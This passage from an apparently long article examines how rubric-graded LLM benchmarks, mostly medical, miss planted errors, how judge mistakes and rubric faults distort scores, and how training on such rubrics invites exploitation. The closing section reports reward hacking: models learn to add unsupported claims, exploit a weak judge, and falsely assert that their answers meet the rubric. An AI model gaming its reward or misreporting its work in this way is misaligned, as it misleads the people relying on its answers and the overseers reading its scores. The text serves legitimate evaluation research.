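| Missed contraindication | 94% | 47% | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% | 0.761 |
| Over-triage | 72% | 47% | 46.6% | 41.8% | 11.6% | 0.675 |
| Omission | 94% | 35% | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% | 0.615 |
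| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 41% | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% | 0.593 |
| Overgeneralisation | 67% | 64% | 20.3% | 69.7% | 9.9% | 0.552 |
| Dosage error | 100% | 72% | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 0.541 |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 79% | 17.8% | 72.6% | 9.6% | 0.541 |
| Additional diagnosis | 72% | 80% | 19.0% | 66.8% | 14.2% | 0.524 |
| Threshold error | 100% | 88% | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 0.518 |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 95% | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 0.516 |

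The sound answer won most pairs only for under-triage, treatment errors and missed contraindications. In every review of a dosage or threshold error, the reviewer said the error could change the patient's care, yet about 70% of pairs with such errors tied. Each error type had only 18 reviews, so the percentages in the second column are rough, but the small sample can't explain a mismatch this large.

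The third column suggests why. A doctor writing a rubric for a question about chest pain will think of urgency and include a criterion about seeking emergency care, but is unlikely to write down every number an answer might contain and cannot foresee which study a model will invent. Answer U has both kinds of error. Its "under 1%" resembles a threshold error, because the rubric covers the topic but not the figure, and its stroke claim resembles an invented study or an additional diagnosis.

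Surprisingly, more than half of the omission pairs in the table tied, even though presence criteria should be good at detecting missing content and most of the rubrics had a relevant criterion. Perhaps the rest of a long answer often contained enough to meet the criterion.

Farrow and colleagues also compared specific with generic criteria. HealthBench has 34 generic criteria that recur across conversations, while physicians wrote each of the others for a single conversation. When the researchers treated each criterion as the whole rubric, specific criteria about the altered content had an AUROC of 0.61 and generic ones 0.54. Specific criteria about anything else had an AUROC of 0.51, no better than chance.

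For threshold errors, relevant specific criteria reached 0.64 and generic ones 0.50. For treatment errors, the figures were 0.68 and 0.67. Apparently, a judge can recognise a plainly wrong treatment using a generic criterion, but can recognise a wrong cut-off only if the criterion states the correct one.

Even 0.61 is low for criteria about the thing that changed. One reason is that relevance is defined loosely, so a criterion counts as relevant to a dosage error if it mentions the drug, even if it doesn't give the dose. For example, the trial rubric's criterion on dizziness would count as relevant to U's wrong percentage, and U still meets it.

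The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks. The error types ranked in nearly the same order on LiveMedBench as on HealthBench. Only omissions, treatment errors and missed contraindications had an AUROC clearly above chance on all three benchmarks. Adding a criterion for each error type caught some of the missed errors, as did checking claims against search results.

### When a wrong answer replaces the right one

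In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues used MedHallu, a benchmark that pairs the correct answer to a medical research question with a plausible wrong one written by a language model. They kept 490 pairs in which the correct answer made sense without the study it came from. Each pair's difficulty rating in MedHallu (easy, medium or hard) depends on how many of three strong models failed to spot the wrong answer.

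The researchers graded each pair with several rubrics. One used the same 12 generic criteria, such as "must be medically accurate", for every question. Another came from the RubricHub method and had about 29 criteria per question, most of them naming specific facts. The table shows the paired AUROC for the strongest judge, GPT-4.1, and the smallest, Qwen3-14B.

| Judge | Rubric | Easy | Medium | Hard |
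|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Generic | 0.933 | 0.863 | 0.641 |
| GPT-4.1 | RubricHub | 0.907 | 0.798 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3-14B | Generic | 0.757 | 0.662 | 0.397 |
| Qwen3-14B | RubricHub | 0.903 | 0.745 | 0.736 |

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the generic rubric did clearly worse on hard pairs and slightly better on easy and medium ones, where the margins of error overlap. A generic accuracy criterion relies on facts the judge learned in training. GPT-4.1 had learned enough for the easier questions, while Qwen3-14B needed the facts in the rubric. On hard pairs with the generic rubric, Qwen3-14B scored the wrong answer higher almost twice as often as the right one.

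Writing a rubric for each question doesn't help if the rubric contains no facts. The researchers also tried OpenRubrics, a method that produces about eight criteria per question but aims for general principles. It reached an overall AUROC of 0.669 with GPT-4.1, below the 0.794 of the 12 generic criteria.

To test whether fact-checking criteria were responsible for RubricHub's results, the researchers sorted all 5,633 of its criteria for the 195 hard pairs. They counted a criterion as fact-checking if a textbook alone was enough to decide whether an answer met it, and 79% of the criteria qualified. Without those criteria, GPT-4.1's AUROC on the hard pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, ties rose from 3.6% to 39%, and wins dropped from 77% to 47%.

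These AUROCs are much higher than those for planted errors, probably for two reasons. In MedHallu, the wrong answer replaces the right one, so the expected fact is missing and the presence criteria for it fail, whereas a planted error leaves nearly all the expected content in place. RubricHub also received most of the abstract of the study behind each question. A small language model that only checked whether this text supported an answer did almost as well as the rubrics on the hard pairs. Someone writing a rubric for a new question will rarely have such a good source for the answer.

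### Negated sentences and irrelevant ones

A cruder test is to damage more and more of a response and track how fast the score falls. In *RubricRobustness* (2026), Sharma, Kenstler and Liu did this with HealthBench and with WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests to chatbots. They negated or deleted sentences, or added irrelevant material.

Scores fell sharply as the researchers negated more sentences, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant additions had much less effect. The researchers often had to disturb more than 35% of the sentences before the score dropped by a quarter.

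Criteria that reward the presence of expected content would produce this difference, because negating "nobody over 75 took part" removes content that a criterion requires, while adding text leaves that content intact. HealthBench also has penalties and some style criteria, which may explain why the score eventually fell.

*RubricAtlas* (2026) reports a similar contrast for 30 research reports written by AI agents. When the researchers deleted every passage that answered a particular question, the score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another. Adding 40% irrelevant text or duplicating paragraphs made no detectable difference. With only 30 reports, however, the experiment could not rule out effects smaller than about 3 points out of 100.

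A reader can skip an irrelevant paragraph but may act on a false claim that a drug prevents strokes. These experiments therefore show how little scores respond to added text in general, while the errors that Farrow and colleagues planted are better evidence about false additions.

### Is the rubric or the judge to blame?

A tie does not prove that the rubric lacked a criterion for the error, because the judge may have had one and still missed the error. Other experiments suggest that this happens often.

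Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, made small edits that each violated one known criterion and asked two judge models to grade the result. The judges identified the violated criterion, and no other, in 27% and 34% of cases. These rates are low partly because one mistake on any other criterion counts as a failure. A judge that gets 90% of verdicts right would get all 11 criteria of a typical HealthBench rubric right only about 31% of the time. Such a judge would therefore usually make at least one mistake per rubric, which can hide a planted error or create a false win.

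*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on one HealthBench criterion at a time. A model wrote one response that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge should have reversed its verdict between the two, but did so in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the responses, so some may not have met or violated the criterion as intended. The result is a reason to be cautious about small judges, but it is little evidence about the best ones.

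Farrow and colleagues checked how much their own findings depended on the judge by having three models grade the same 2,039 HealthBench pairs.

| Judge | Win | Tie | Loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 59.9% | 9.3% | 0.608 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8% | 51.6% | 8.6% | 0.656 |
| GLM 5.2 | 40.9% | 42.0% | 17.2% | 0.619 |

Ties were the most common result for every judge, and no judge favoured the sound answer in most pairs. But the choice of judge mattered a great deal for some errors. For additional diagnoses, the AUROC was 0.51 with GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, and 0.78 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. For threshold errors (wrong cut-offs), it was about 0.54 with all three judges. A better judge can apparently make up for some gaps in a rubric, presumably where a generic criterion lets it use its own knowledge, but threshold errors remained hard to detect. The newest models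 might do better on those too.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Changing six tokens in an otherwise unchanged answer does not reproduce the way models make mistakes. A natural error may affect several sentences or come with other errors, which could make it easier to detect. The planted errors do belong to types that earlier studies found in real answers. Yang and colleagues based their planted errors more closely on natural ones. They had a model compare better and worse responses to 1,000 tasks and turned the faults of the worse ones into 201 reusable instructions for planting an error.

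The mix of errors also affects the average. Invented evidence, the least detected type in the table, accounts for 436 of the 1,921 HealthBench pairs, which might make the benchmark look worse than it is. But the effect is small, since giving the 12 types in the table equal weight raises the average AUROC only from the reported 0.599 to 0.62. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026), which applies mutation testing to judges of software diagrams, warns of the opposite problem, that easy planted errors can make a judge look better than it is on subtle ones.

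Nobody verified that o3's original answers were error-free. Both versions of a pair contain any errors that were already there, so the comparison still isolates the planted one. But a planted error cannot lower the score on a criterion the original already fails. The original answers earned only about 61% of the available points, so this may explain some of the ties.

Weaker answers produced fewer ties, whereas they should have produced more if that were the main cause. OpenBioLLM-70B, an older medical model, scored only 0.19 on HealthBench. When the same model planted errors in both sets of answers, 39% of pairs tied for OpenBioLLM-70B, with an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 60% and 0.608 for o3. Length explains part of the difference, because the median o3 answer was more than twice as long and errors in longer answers affected the score less often. A test on short, weak answers may therefore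 overstate how sensitive a rubric will be to errors in a strong model's long answers.

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. The tahini recipe, the WildBench results and the research reports in *RubricAtlas* show that similar failures occur outside medicine, but they don't show how often a false claim leaves the score unchanged in fields such as law or finance. Rubrics in fields with fewer critical numbers might miss fewer false claims. Anyone who relies on a rubric in another field needs to run the test in that field.

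### Running the test on a new rubric

The experiments suggest the following procedure.

1. Collect responses of the length and quality that the rubric will have to grade.
2. List the errors that would matter to a reader, preferably from real bad responses. Include additions as well as distortions.
3. Have someone who has not seen the criteria plant one error in each copy, and have an expert confirm that it is an error and that it matters.
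4. Grade both versions in separate calls with the judge that will be used in practice.
5. Grade the unchanged response a second time. Any difference between its two scores is noise, and the effect of a planted error has to stand out from it.
6. Count wins, ties and losses separately for each error type.
7. For each tie, look for a criterion about the altered content. If there is none, the rubric has a gap. If there is one and the judge still marked it as met, either the wording is too loose or the judge made a mistake.

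*RubricAtlas* took the fifth step and found that one judge's scores shifted by 2.5 points on average even though the reports had not changed. Another control is to reword a response without changing its meaning, which should not change the score. *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source library, generates both edits that preserve a response's meaning and edits that change it.

Another example from Yang and colleagues shows why the last step is useful. The task was to estimate how many words people speak on Earth each day, and the planted error was the calculation 130 × 60 = 78,000, which is ten times too high. The final estimate stayed the same, so it no longer followed from the steps before it. The rubric already had a criterion requiring consistent arithmetic with no major calculation errors, but the judge gave the flawed answer full marks on it in repeated gradings. The system then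 reworded that criterion, without adding a new one, to require that each intermediate calculation be correct, and the flawed answer's score fell from 100 to 82.

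## Reading a benchmark score: ceilings, missed criteria and errors outside the rubric

Planted-error tests need the rubric, the responses and a judge, but someone reading a benchmark result usually has only a score, such as 92%. The missing 8% doesn't measure how much of the answer is wrong. Some of those points may have been lost for reasons unrelated to the answer's quality, and its worst errors may not have lowered the score.

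### Where the missing points go

A response can fall short of 100% on a positive-only rubric because it left out something it should have contained, because the rubric asks for something that no good answer would contain, or because the judge made a mistake. Judge mistakes can also raise the score. In percentage points:

$$\text{score} = 100 - \text{missed} - \text{unreachable} + \text{judge error}$$

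"Missed" is the total points for criteria that a good answer should meet but this response did not. "Unreachable" is the total points for criteria that no good answer should meet. "Judge error" is the points awarded undeservedly minus the points wrongly withheld. The formula assumes that the response meets none of the unreachable criteria.

None of these terms includes errors outside the rubric, which are faults that no criterion checks. In the trial example, every criterion is reachable and the judge makes no mistakes. Answer P misses 20 of the 100 points but contains no false statements, while Answer U gets all 100 points and contains two false statements. An answer that scores 100% can therefore still contain errors, and a score of 90% does not mean that a tenth of the answer is wrong.

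The number of missing points is also a poor guide to how serious an omission is. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, a benchmark of 101 research tasks, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give 4 or 5 points to criteria that any adequate answer must meet and at most 3 to optional ones. They note that a score of 60% could mean that an answer has dangerous gaps in the core requirements or that it is sound and only lacks polish.

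In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) measure "failure score retention", the highest score a response can get if it fails one essential criterion and meets all the others. If all four criteria in the trial rubric are essential, the figure is 80%, which is Answer P's score. In longer rubrics, such a failure lowers the score less. With 26 equally weighted criteria, about the average number in ResearchRubrics, a response that fails one essential criterion and meets the rest still scores 96%.

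Some rubrics even give essential criteria fewer points. Aich and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to simulate five experts for each task, who voted on whether each criterion was essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts, criteria with more points tended to receive fewer votes. Because the voters were simulated, this count partly reflects how GPT-5.5 rates importance, but it is a reason to look at which criteria a model missed as well as how many points it lost.

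### Two models with invented scores

Suppose two models answer the same questions, and 5% of the points are for criteria that a good answer should not meet. Neither model meets those criteria, and the judge makes no mistakes. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 92% | 86% |
| Shortfall from 100% | 8 points | 14 points |
| Unreachable | 5 points | 5 points |
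| Missed | 3 points | 9 points |
| Unsupported claims per answer | 3 | 0.5 |

Model A missed 3 of the 95 points that a good answer could earn, and Model B missed 9. Both did better than a reader would guess from their scores, and A covered more of the expected content.

The calculation leaves out the last row, so the ranking does not measure unsupported claims. In this example, A ranks first but makes six times as many unsupported claims as B. If each answer contains 20 claims, 15% of A's claims and 2.5% of B's are unsupported, and neither percentage is close to that model's shortfall.

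Which model is better depends on the reader. An expert who checks every claim might prefer A, because B omits more. A patient who will act on the answer is probably better off with B.

Real research tools can differ in a similar way. On ResearchRubrics, Google's Gemini Deep Research came first of three systems with 67.7%, and Perplexity's came last with 56.6%. Sharma and colleagues report 111 citations with 81% accuracy for Gemini and 31 with 90% accuracy for Perplexity, which implies more than 20 faulty citations for Gemini and about 3 for Perplexity. A faulty citation does not make the claim itself false, and ResearchRubrics includes some criteria on references and some penalties. Even so, Gemini scored higher than Perplexity with lower citation accuracy.

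### The formal and the practical maximum

A rubric ceiling is the highest score a rubric can give, or the highest a good response can reach in practice. Responses that reach the ceiling get the same score even if they differ in quality.

A response that earns all the listed points reaches the formal maximum, and no further improvement can raise its score. If Answer F also explained how precise the 8 mmHg estimate was, it would be more useful to a doctor, but it would still score 10 out of 10.

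The practical maximum is below 100% if some criteria are rigid or mistaken. Suppose the author of the trial rubric misreads the report and adds a 1-point criterion, "States that the results apply to adults of all ages". Nobody over 75 took part, so a faithful summary fails this criterion. Answer F now scores 10 out of 11, or 91%. A summary that meets the original criteria and also makes the false claim scores 100%.

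A score above the practical maximum is therefore a warning sign. A score of 97% for Model A would mean that either the judge gave it undeserved points or it met criteria that a good answer would fail.

One way to estimate the practical maximum score is to show a model the rubric before it answers. Mahmoud and colleagues did this for a different purpose with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They gave it every criterion and told it to follow the criteria closely, but to stay truthful if one would require a falsehood. Its answers scored 75% on medical questions and 65% on science questions, as judged by the consensus of three frontier models.

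So even when given the list, the model missed a quarter to a third of the points. A stronger model would probably have earned more of them, so this result doesn't show that they are unreachable. A rubric's author could repeat the test with the strongest available model and have an expert review the criteria it still fails. Some of these will be hard but fair, and the others lower the practical maximum.

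### RIFT, a list of rubric faults

Rigid and mistaken criteria are among the faults listed in RIFT (RubrIc-Failure Taxonomy). Aich and colleagues based it partly on long-standing research into whether an educational test's questions match what the test is supposed to measure. Dixit and Hosseini used an earlier version with eight faults. The examples in the table are invented additions or changes to the trial rubric.

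| Fault | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | The wording leaves the standard to the judge's taste | "Explains the result well" |
| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles requirements that could have separate scores | "States the 8 mmHg difference and the 12 weeks" |
| Ungrounded | The judge has to check a fact without receiving the fact or a source for it | "Gives the correct share of patients who stopped" |
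| Misaligned or rigid | The criterion grades the wrong thing, assumes something false or is stricter than the task | "Gives the blood pressure result in the first sentence" |
| Missing criteria | The rubric omits a checkable requirement of the task | Nothing on whether the trial measured the claimed benefits |
| Hackable | A response can score high without being much better | Every criterion asks only for a keyword |
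| Low signal | Responses of different quality get nearly the same score | Every criterion asks for something obvious, such as the name of the drug |
| Redundant | Several criteria reward the same content | One criterion for "12 weeks" and another for the length of the trial |

The current version lists nine faults. It separates misaligned criteria from rigid ones, drops "low signal" and adds "miscalibrated weighting", which includes the backward weights in the 10 rubrics.

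Misaligned and rigid criteria create points that good answers cannot earn, while subjective and ungrounded criteria make judge mistakes more likely. Redundant criteria deduct points more than once for a single omission. If a criterion is missing, the error it would have caught does not lower the score.

Readers can easily overlook the difference between a criterion that an answer fails to meet and one that the rubric lacks. Answer P loses 2 points because it doesn't meet the criterion on the trial's length, which is a fault in the answer. Answer U avoids a deduction because of a fault in the trial rubric, which has no criterion on unmeasured benefits.

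### How many criteria have these faults

Dixit and Hosseini used five language models to search HealthBench Professional and its 1,135 criteria for the eight faults, and published the results in September 2026. The table compares the findings of GPT-5.4, the main model, with those of the majority of the five.

| Fault | Share of | GPT-5.4 | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing criteria | conversations | 97.7% | 89.1% |
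| Misaligned or rigid | criteria | 65.4% | 55.9% |
| Ungrounded | criteria | 23.3% | 20.6% |
| Subjective | criteria | 40.7% | 16.4% |
| Non-atomic | criteria | 29.6% | 11.3% |

By majority vote, nearly nine in ten conversations lacked a criterion that the task required. That is plausible, because a HealthBench Professional question has about two criteria on average, which can hardly cover everything a clinician needs from an answer.

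The five models disagreed widely, however, about how many items were faulty and which ones. Depending on the model, the share of non-atomic criteria ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, the share of hackable rubrics from 1.6% to 41.9%, and the share with low signal from 12.4% to 89.7%. The same models agreed much more closely on whether responses met the criteria. The average Cohen's kappa between pairs of models (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement) was between 0.74 and 0.88 for those decisions, but between 0.08 and 0.30 for the various faults.

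No human experts labelled the faults, so nobody knows which of the five models was closest to the truth. In a test with known answers, Aich and colleagues planted one fault in each of 480 copies of expert rubrics, added 60 unaltered originals, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault or answer "none". It was right 56.7% of the time. It identified every misaligned rubric, but only a third of the rubrics it called misaligned had that fault, and it answered "none" for only 18% of the unaltered originals.

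A majority vote removes mistakes that only one or two models make, but it doesn't remove a tendency that most of them share. If other models call rubrics misaligned as readily as Claude Opus 4.8 did, the 55.9% figure is too high.

Models evidently meet many of the flagged criteria, so 55.9% is not the share of points that no answer can earn. A requirement that the blood pressure result come first is too rigid, for example, but many good summaries happen to meet it. If no answer could meet the flagged criteria, and if those criteria carried average points, scores on HealthBench Professional could not rise much above 44%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2% before an adjustment for length.

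### One answer, three scores

Dixit and Hosseini directly measured the effect on scores of only one RIFT fault, non-atomic criteria. To see how the effect arises, suppose the trial rubric's author merges the two 2-point criteria, on the 12 weeks and on dizziness, into one 4-point criterion. Answer P mentions dizziness but not the 12 weeks.

| Version of the rubric | Answer P |
|---|---|
| Two separate criteria worth 2 points each | 8/10 |
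| "States all of the following", worth 4 points | 6/10 |
| "States at least one of the following", worth 4 points | 10/10 |

Dixit and Hosseini split bundled criteria and regraded the same responses. On the affected conversations, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by up to 15.9 points, while splitting "all of" criteria raised them by 18.9 points. If the judge had only become stricter or more lenient between gradings, both sets of scores would have moved in the same direction, so the opposite changes suggest that the bundling had affected the scores.

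The effects partly cancelled out across the whole benchmark. When Qwen3.8 27B graded six models on the 512 conversations that all six had answered, splitting every bundle lowered their scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points. With GLM-5.3 Flash as the judge, the drop was 0.6 to 2.2 points. The order of the models unsurprisingly stayed the same, because the best and worst were more than 12 points apart. In a smaller comparison with a seventh model, two models only 0.3 points apart swapped places under one judge, so a gap of a fraction of a point is too small to rely on.

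The size and direction of the effect of splitting bundled criteria depend on the benchmark. On LiveMedBench, splitting changed scores by less than a point. On MentalHealthBench, which has 1,215 conversations and 5,262 criteria, it mostly raised them, by up to 1.8 points. More than half of that benchmark's "at least one of" bundles are penalties, and when such a penalty is split, a response with one of the listed faults loses only part of the points.

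Splitting a criterion is not always an improvement. A doctor may write "at least one of" because any one of several treatments would be fine, in which case naming one is enough. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that only clinicians can decide which version better reflects the answer's quality.

A benchmark can also soften all-or-nothing criteria by awarding half credit. ResearchRubrics gives half the points for a verdict of "partially satisfied". When Sharma and colleagues counted partial satisfaction as failure, Gemini's score fell from 67.7% to 61.5% and Perplexity's from 56.6% to 48.7%. The judges agreed much better with human graders without the middle verdict, so half credit also makes a score less reliable.

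### What judge mistakes do to a score

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often several judges get a verdict wrong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions, and each judge applied the rubrics to its answers. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

A false positive is a criterion the judge wrongly marked as met, and a false negative is one it wrongly marked as not met. Both rates are percentages of all verdicts, so the false positive rate minus the false negative rate is the net inflation of the score in percentage points, provided that mistakes are equally common on criteria worth many points and those worth few.

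| Judge | Medicine: false positives | Medicine: false negatives | Medicine: net | Science: false positives | Science: false negatives | Science: net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | +1.4 | 4.1 | 2.9 | +1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | +1.6 | 5.5 | 2.4 | +3.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | +3.5 | 19.8 | 4.4 | +15.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | +36.1 | 31.0 | 1.5 | +29.5 |

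GPT-4o-mini inflated science scores by 15.4 points, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5. A judge with low net inflation can still make many mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B inflated medical scores by only half a point, but 9.5% of its verdicts were wrong. These errors nearly cancel out in an average over many responses, but they can distort the score of a single response.

Judge error changes how much of each invented score's shortfall comes from missed criteria. If the judge had inflated Model A's 92% by 1.2 points, A's true coverage would be 90.8%, and missed criteria would account for 4.2 points of its shortfall instead of 3. The same correction would raise the points Model B lost to missed criteria from 9 to 10.2.

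It would be wrong, though, to subtract 15.4 points from every score that GPT-4o-mini awards in science. The number of false positives depends on how many criteria a response fails, because only a failed criterion can receive undeserved credit. Let *m* be the share of criteria that a response truly meets, *a* the share of unmet criteria that the judge wrongly credits, and *b* the share of met criteria that it wrongly rejects. With equal weights, the reported score is

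$$m(1-b) + (1-m)\,a$$

If the science answers met 30% of their criteria, the judge wrongly passed 28% of the unmet criteria (19.8% of all verdicts) and wrongly failed 15% of the met ones (4.4% of all verdicts). The 30% figure seems about right for the small model, which met only 27.6% of presence criteria in a related test. With the same error rates, the judge would give a much stronger model that truly met 95% of the criteria a score of about 82%. It would inflate the small model's score by 15 points and lower the stronger model's by 13.

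These rates would probably not carry over exactly, because a judge is less likely to overlook clearly stated content in a strong model's response. But better responses should still give a judge fewer chances to award undeserved points and more chances to withhold deserved ones. Judge errors can therefore keep even a perfect answer below 100%, and they shrink the gap between the scores of good and bad models. A benchmark's creators need to measure judge error on responses of the quality they intend to grade.

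The panel of frontier models also makes mistakes. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had judged, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to passes and fails. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that human experts agree with one another about as well as the panel agrees with them. The net inflation of 1.2 points is measured against the verdicts of this three-model panel, so the true error remains unknown.

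The researchers also sorted 53,447 cases from their training experiments in which a judge gave credit and none of the three frontier models did. In 36.0% of the cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the response only implied or left out. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related concept or a matching topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same. The 36.0% is another argument against bundling several requirements into one criterion, since a response cannot meet only part of a criterion that asks for one thing.

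### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the strongest models all score about the same because each already meets nearly every criterion that a good model is likely to meet. Any remaining differences between them involve things the criteria don't cover. OpenAI publishes scores on four versions of HealthBench, including HealthBench Consensus, which uses criteria that several physicians agreed on, and HealthBench Hard, which consists of conversations that earlier models handled badly.

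| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |

HealthBench Consensus is clearly saturated. Five OpenAI models scored between 95.1 and 95.6, and a newer model did not reliably do better.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored only 58.3 on the main HealthBench, but OpenAI believes the benchmark is approaching a "noise ceiling" for frontier models, above which score differences mostly reflect noise. If that is right, better models could not gain much of the missing 42 points. OpenAI does not break down the shortfall, but rigid criteria and judge mistakes likely account for part of it. A benchmark can therefore saturate far below 100%, and the clearest sign is that scores stop rising while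 models improve on other tests.

OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, so they don't measure coverage alone. Longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, so on the main HealthBench a response loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains points at the same rate below it. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and GPT-6 Astra 56.9. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 2,313 characters and Astra's 1,760, so the adjustment put Astra ahead.

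The adjustment reduces the benefit of padding, but it doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones. The false sentence "The drug also prevents strokes." has 31 characters and would lower Answer U's score by about 0.2 points, as would any true sentence of the same length.

OpenAI's own results suggest that a saturated score can miss differences in accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have the same score on HealthBench Consensus, but Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol on ChatGPT conversations where users had reported factual errors. That test was not specifically about health and deliberately used difficult cases, so it does not prove that the two models differ in accuracy on the HealthBench questions, but if they do, the difference does not show in their Consensus scores.

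OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress. Scores on it rose by 12.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI found that gains on it predicted gains on the company's other internal tests much better than gains on the older versions did. But a benchmark that separates strong models well can still fail to detect false statements, and HealthBench Professional was the least sensitive of the three medical benchmarks to planted errors.

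## Training models on rubrics that mostly reward presence

A rubric with few penalties makes a benchmark's scores misleading. If a developer trains a model on the same rubric, the missing penalties also affect what the model writes. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and a model can score higher by making more claims, because some of them meet criteria and most of the false ones don't lower the score.

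### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program or judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics extend this method to tasks where no program can check the answer.

A common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, often 8 or 16, and a judge grades each one against the rubric. The score becomes the reward *R*ᵢ, which the algorithm compares with the average of the group's *G* responses:

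$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Training makes a response more likely if this difference, called its advantage, is positive and less likely if it is negative. Many versions also divide the difference by the group's standard deviation, which doesn't change its sign.

Suppose a model writes Answers F, U and P as one group. Their rewards are 1, 1 and 0.8, with an average of 0.933. Subtracting the average gives F and U an advantage of +0.067 each, and P an advantage of −0.133. Training therefore reinforces U, which contains a false claim about strokes, as much as F, and makes the faithful Answer P less likely.

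The incentive to add claims follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose a further claim has probability *p* of meeting an unmet criterion worth *w* points and probability *q* of triggering a penalty of *d* points, and the rubric has *W* points in total. The expected change in the reward is

$$\frac{p\,w - q\,d}{W}$$

In a positive-only rubric *d* is 0, so adding a claim raises the expected reward whenever the claim has any chance of meeting a criterion, however likely it is to be false. The model can learn to add such claims without seeing the rubric, because its answers vary and the algorithm reinforces the ones that score well.

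### The experiment of Mahmoud and colleagues

A model's reward can rise without its answers improving, either because the judge makes mistakes or because the rubric leaves something out. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues published an experiment that separates these two causes.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, and presence criteria accounted for about 90% of the points. Each field had one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger, more expensive judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The four runs otherwise used the same setup.

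The three frontier models used to measure judge error were also the reference judges here, and they took no part in the training. They graded the trained model's answers with the same rubrics, which showed where the training judge had given undeserved credit. They also compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it. If these judges change their preference when the rubric is removed, the training judge's mistakes cannot be the reason.

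### Judge exploitation

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They then calculated the share, weighted by points, that all three reference models rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

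By the end of the weak-judge runs, most newly credited criteria were ones that no reference model marked as met. With the strong judge, this share was much lower but never close to zero. The share again rose by about 25 percentage points when the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger models, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

The damage also appeared in HealthBench scores. The original model scored 0.214. Training with the weak judge raised the score to a peak of 0.293 after 200 steps, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. The weak judge's scores kept rising, so a developer who watched only those would not have known when to stop training.

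Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and a program calculates how much less probability the same model assigns to those answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the reference models' scores.

*OPD Before RL* reports another example of such exploitation, in which one model increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation was missing. Late in training, a keyword search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses for claims of correctness or compliance, though some of these responses may have deserved their marks. For 41.2% of prompts, all eight responses received full marks, so their scores no longer distinguished them.

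*MetaRubric* (2026) proposes limiting the credit for each criterion according to how much of the requirement the response covers and how well it supports that content. This addresses responses that only claim to meet a criterion. A perfect judge would eliminate judge exploitation, but it would still give Answer U full marks.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

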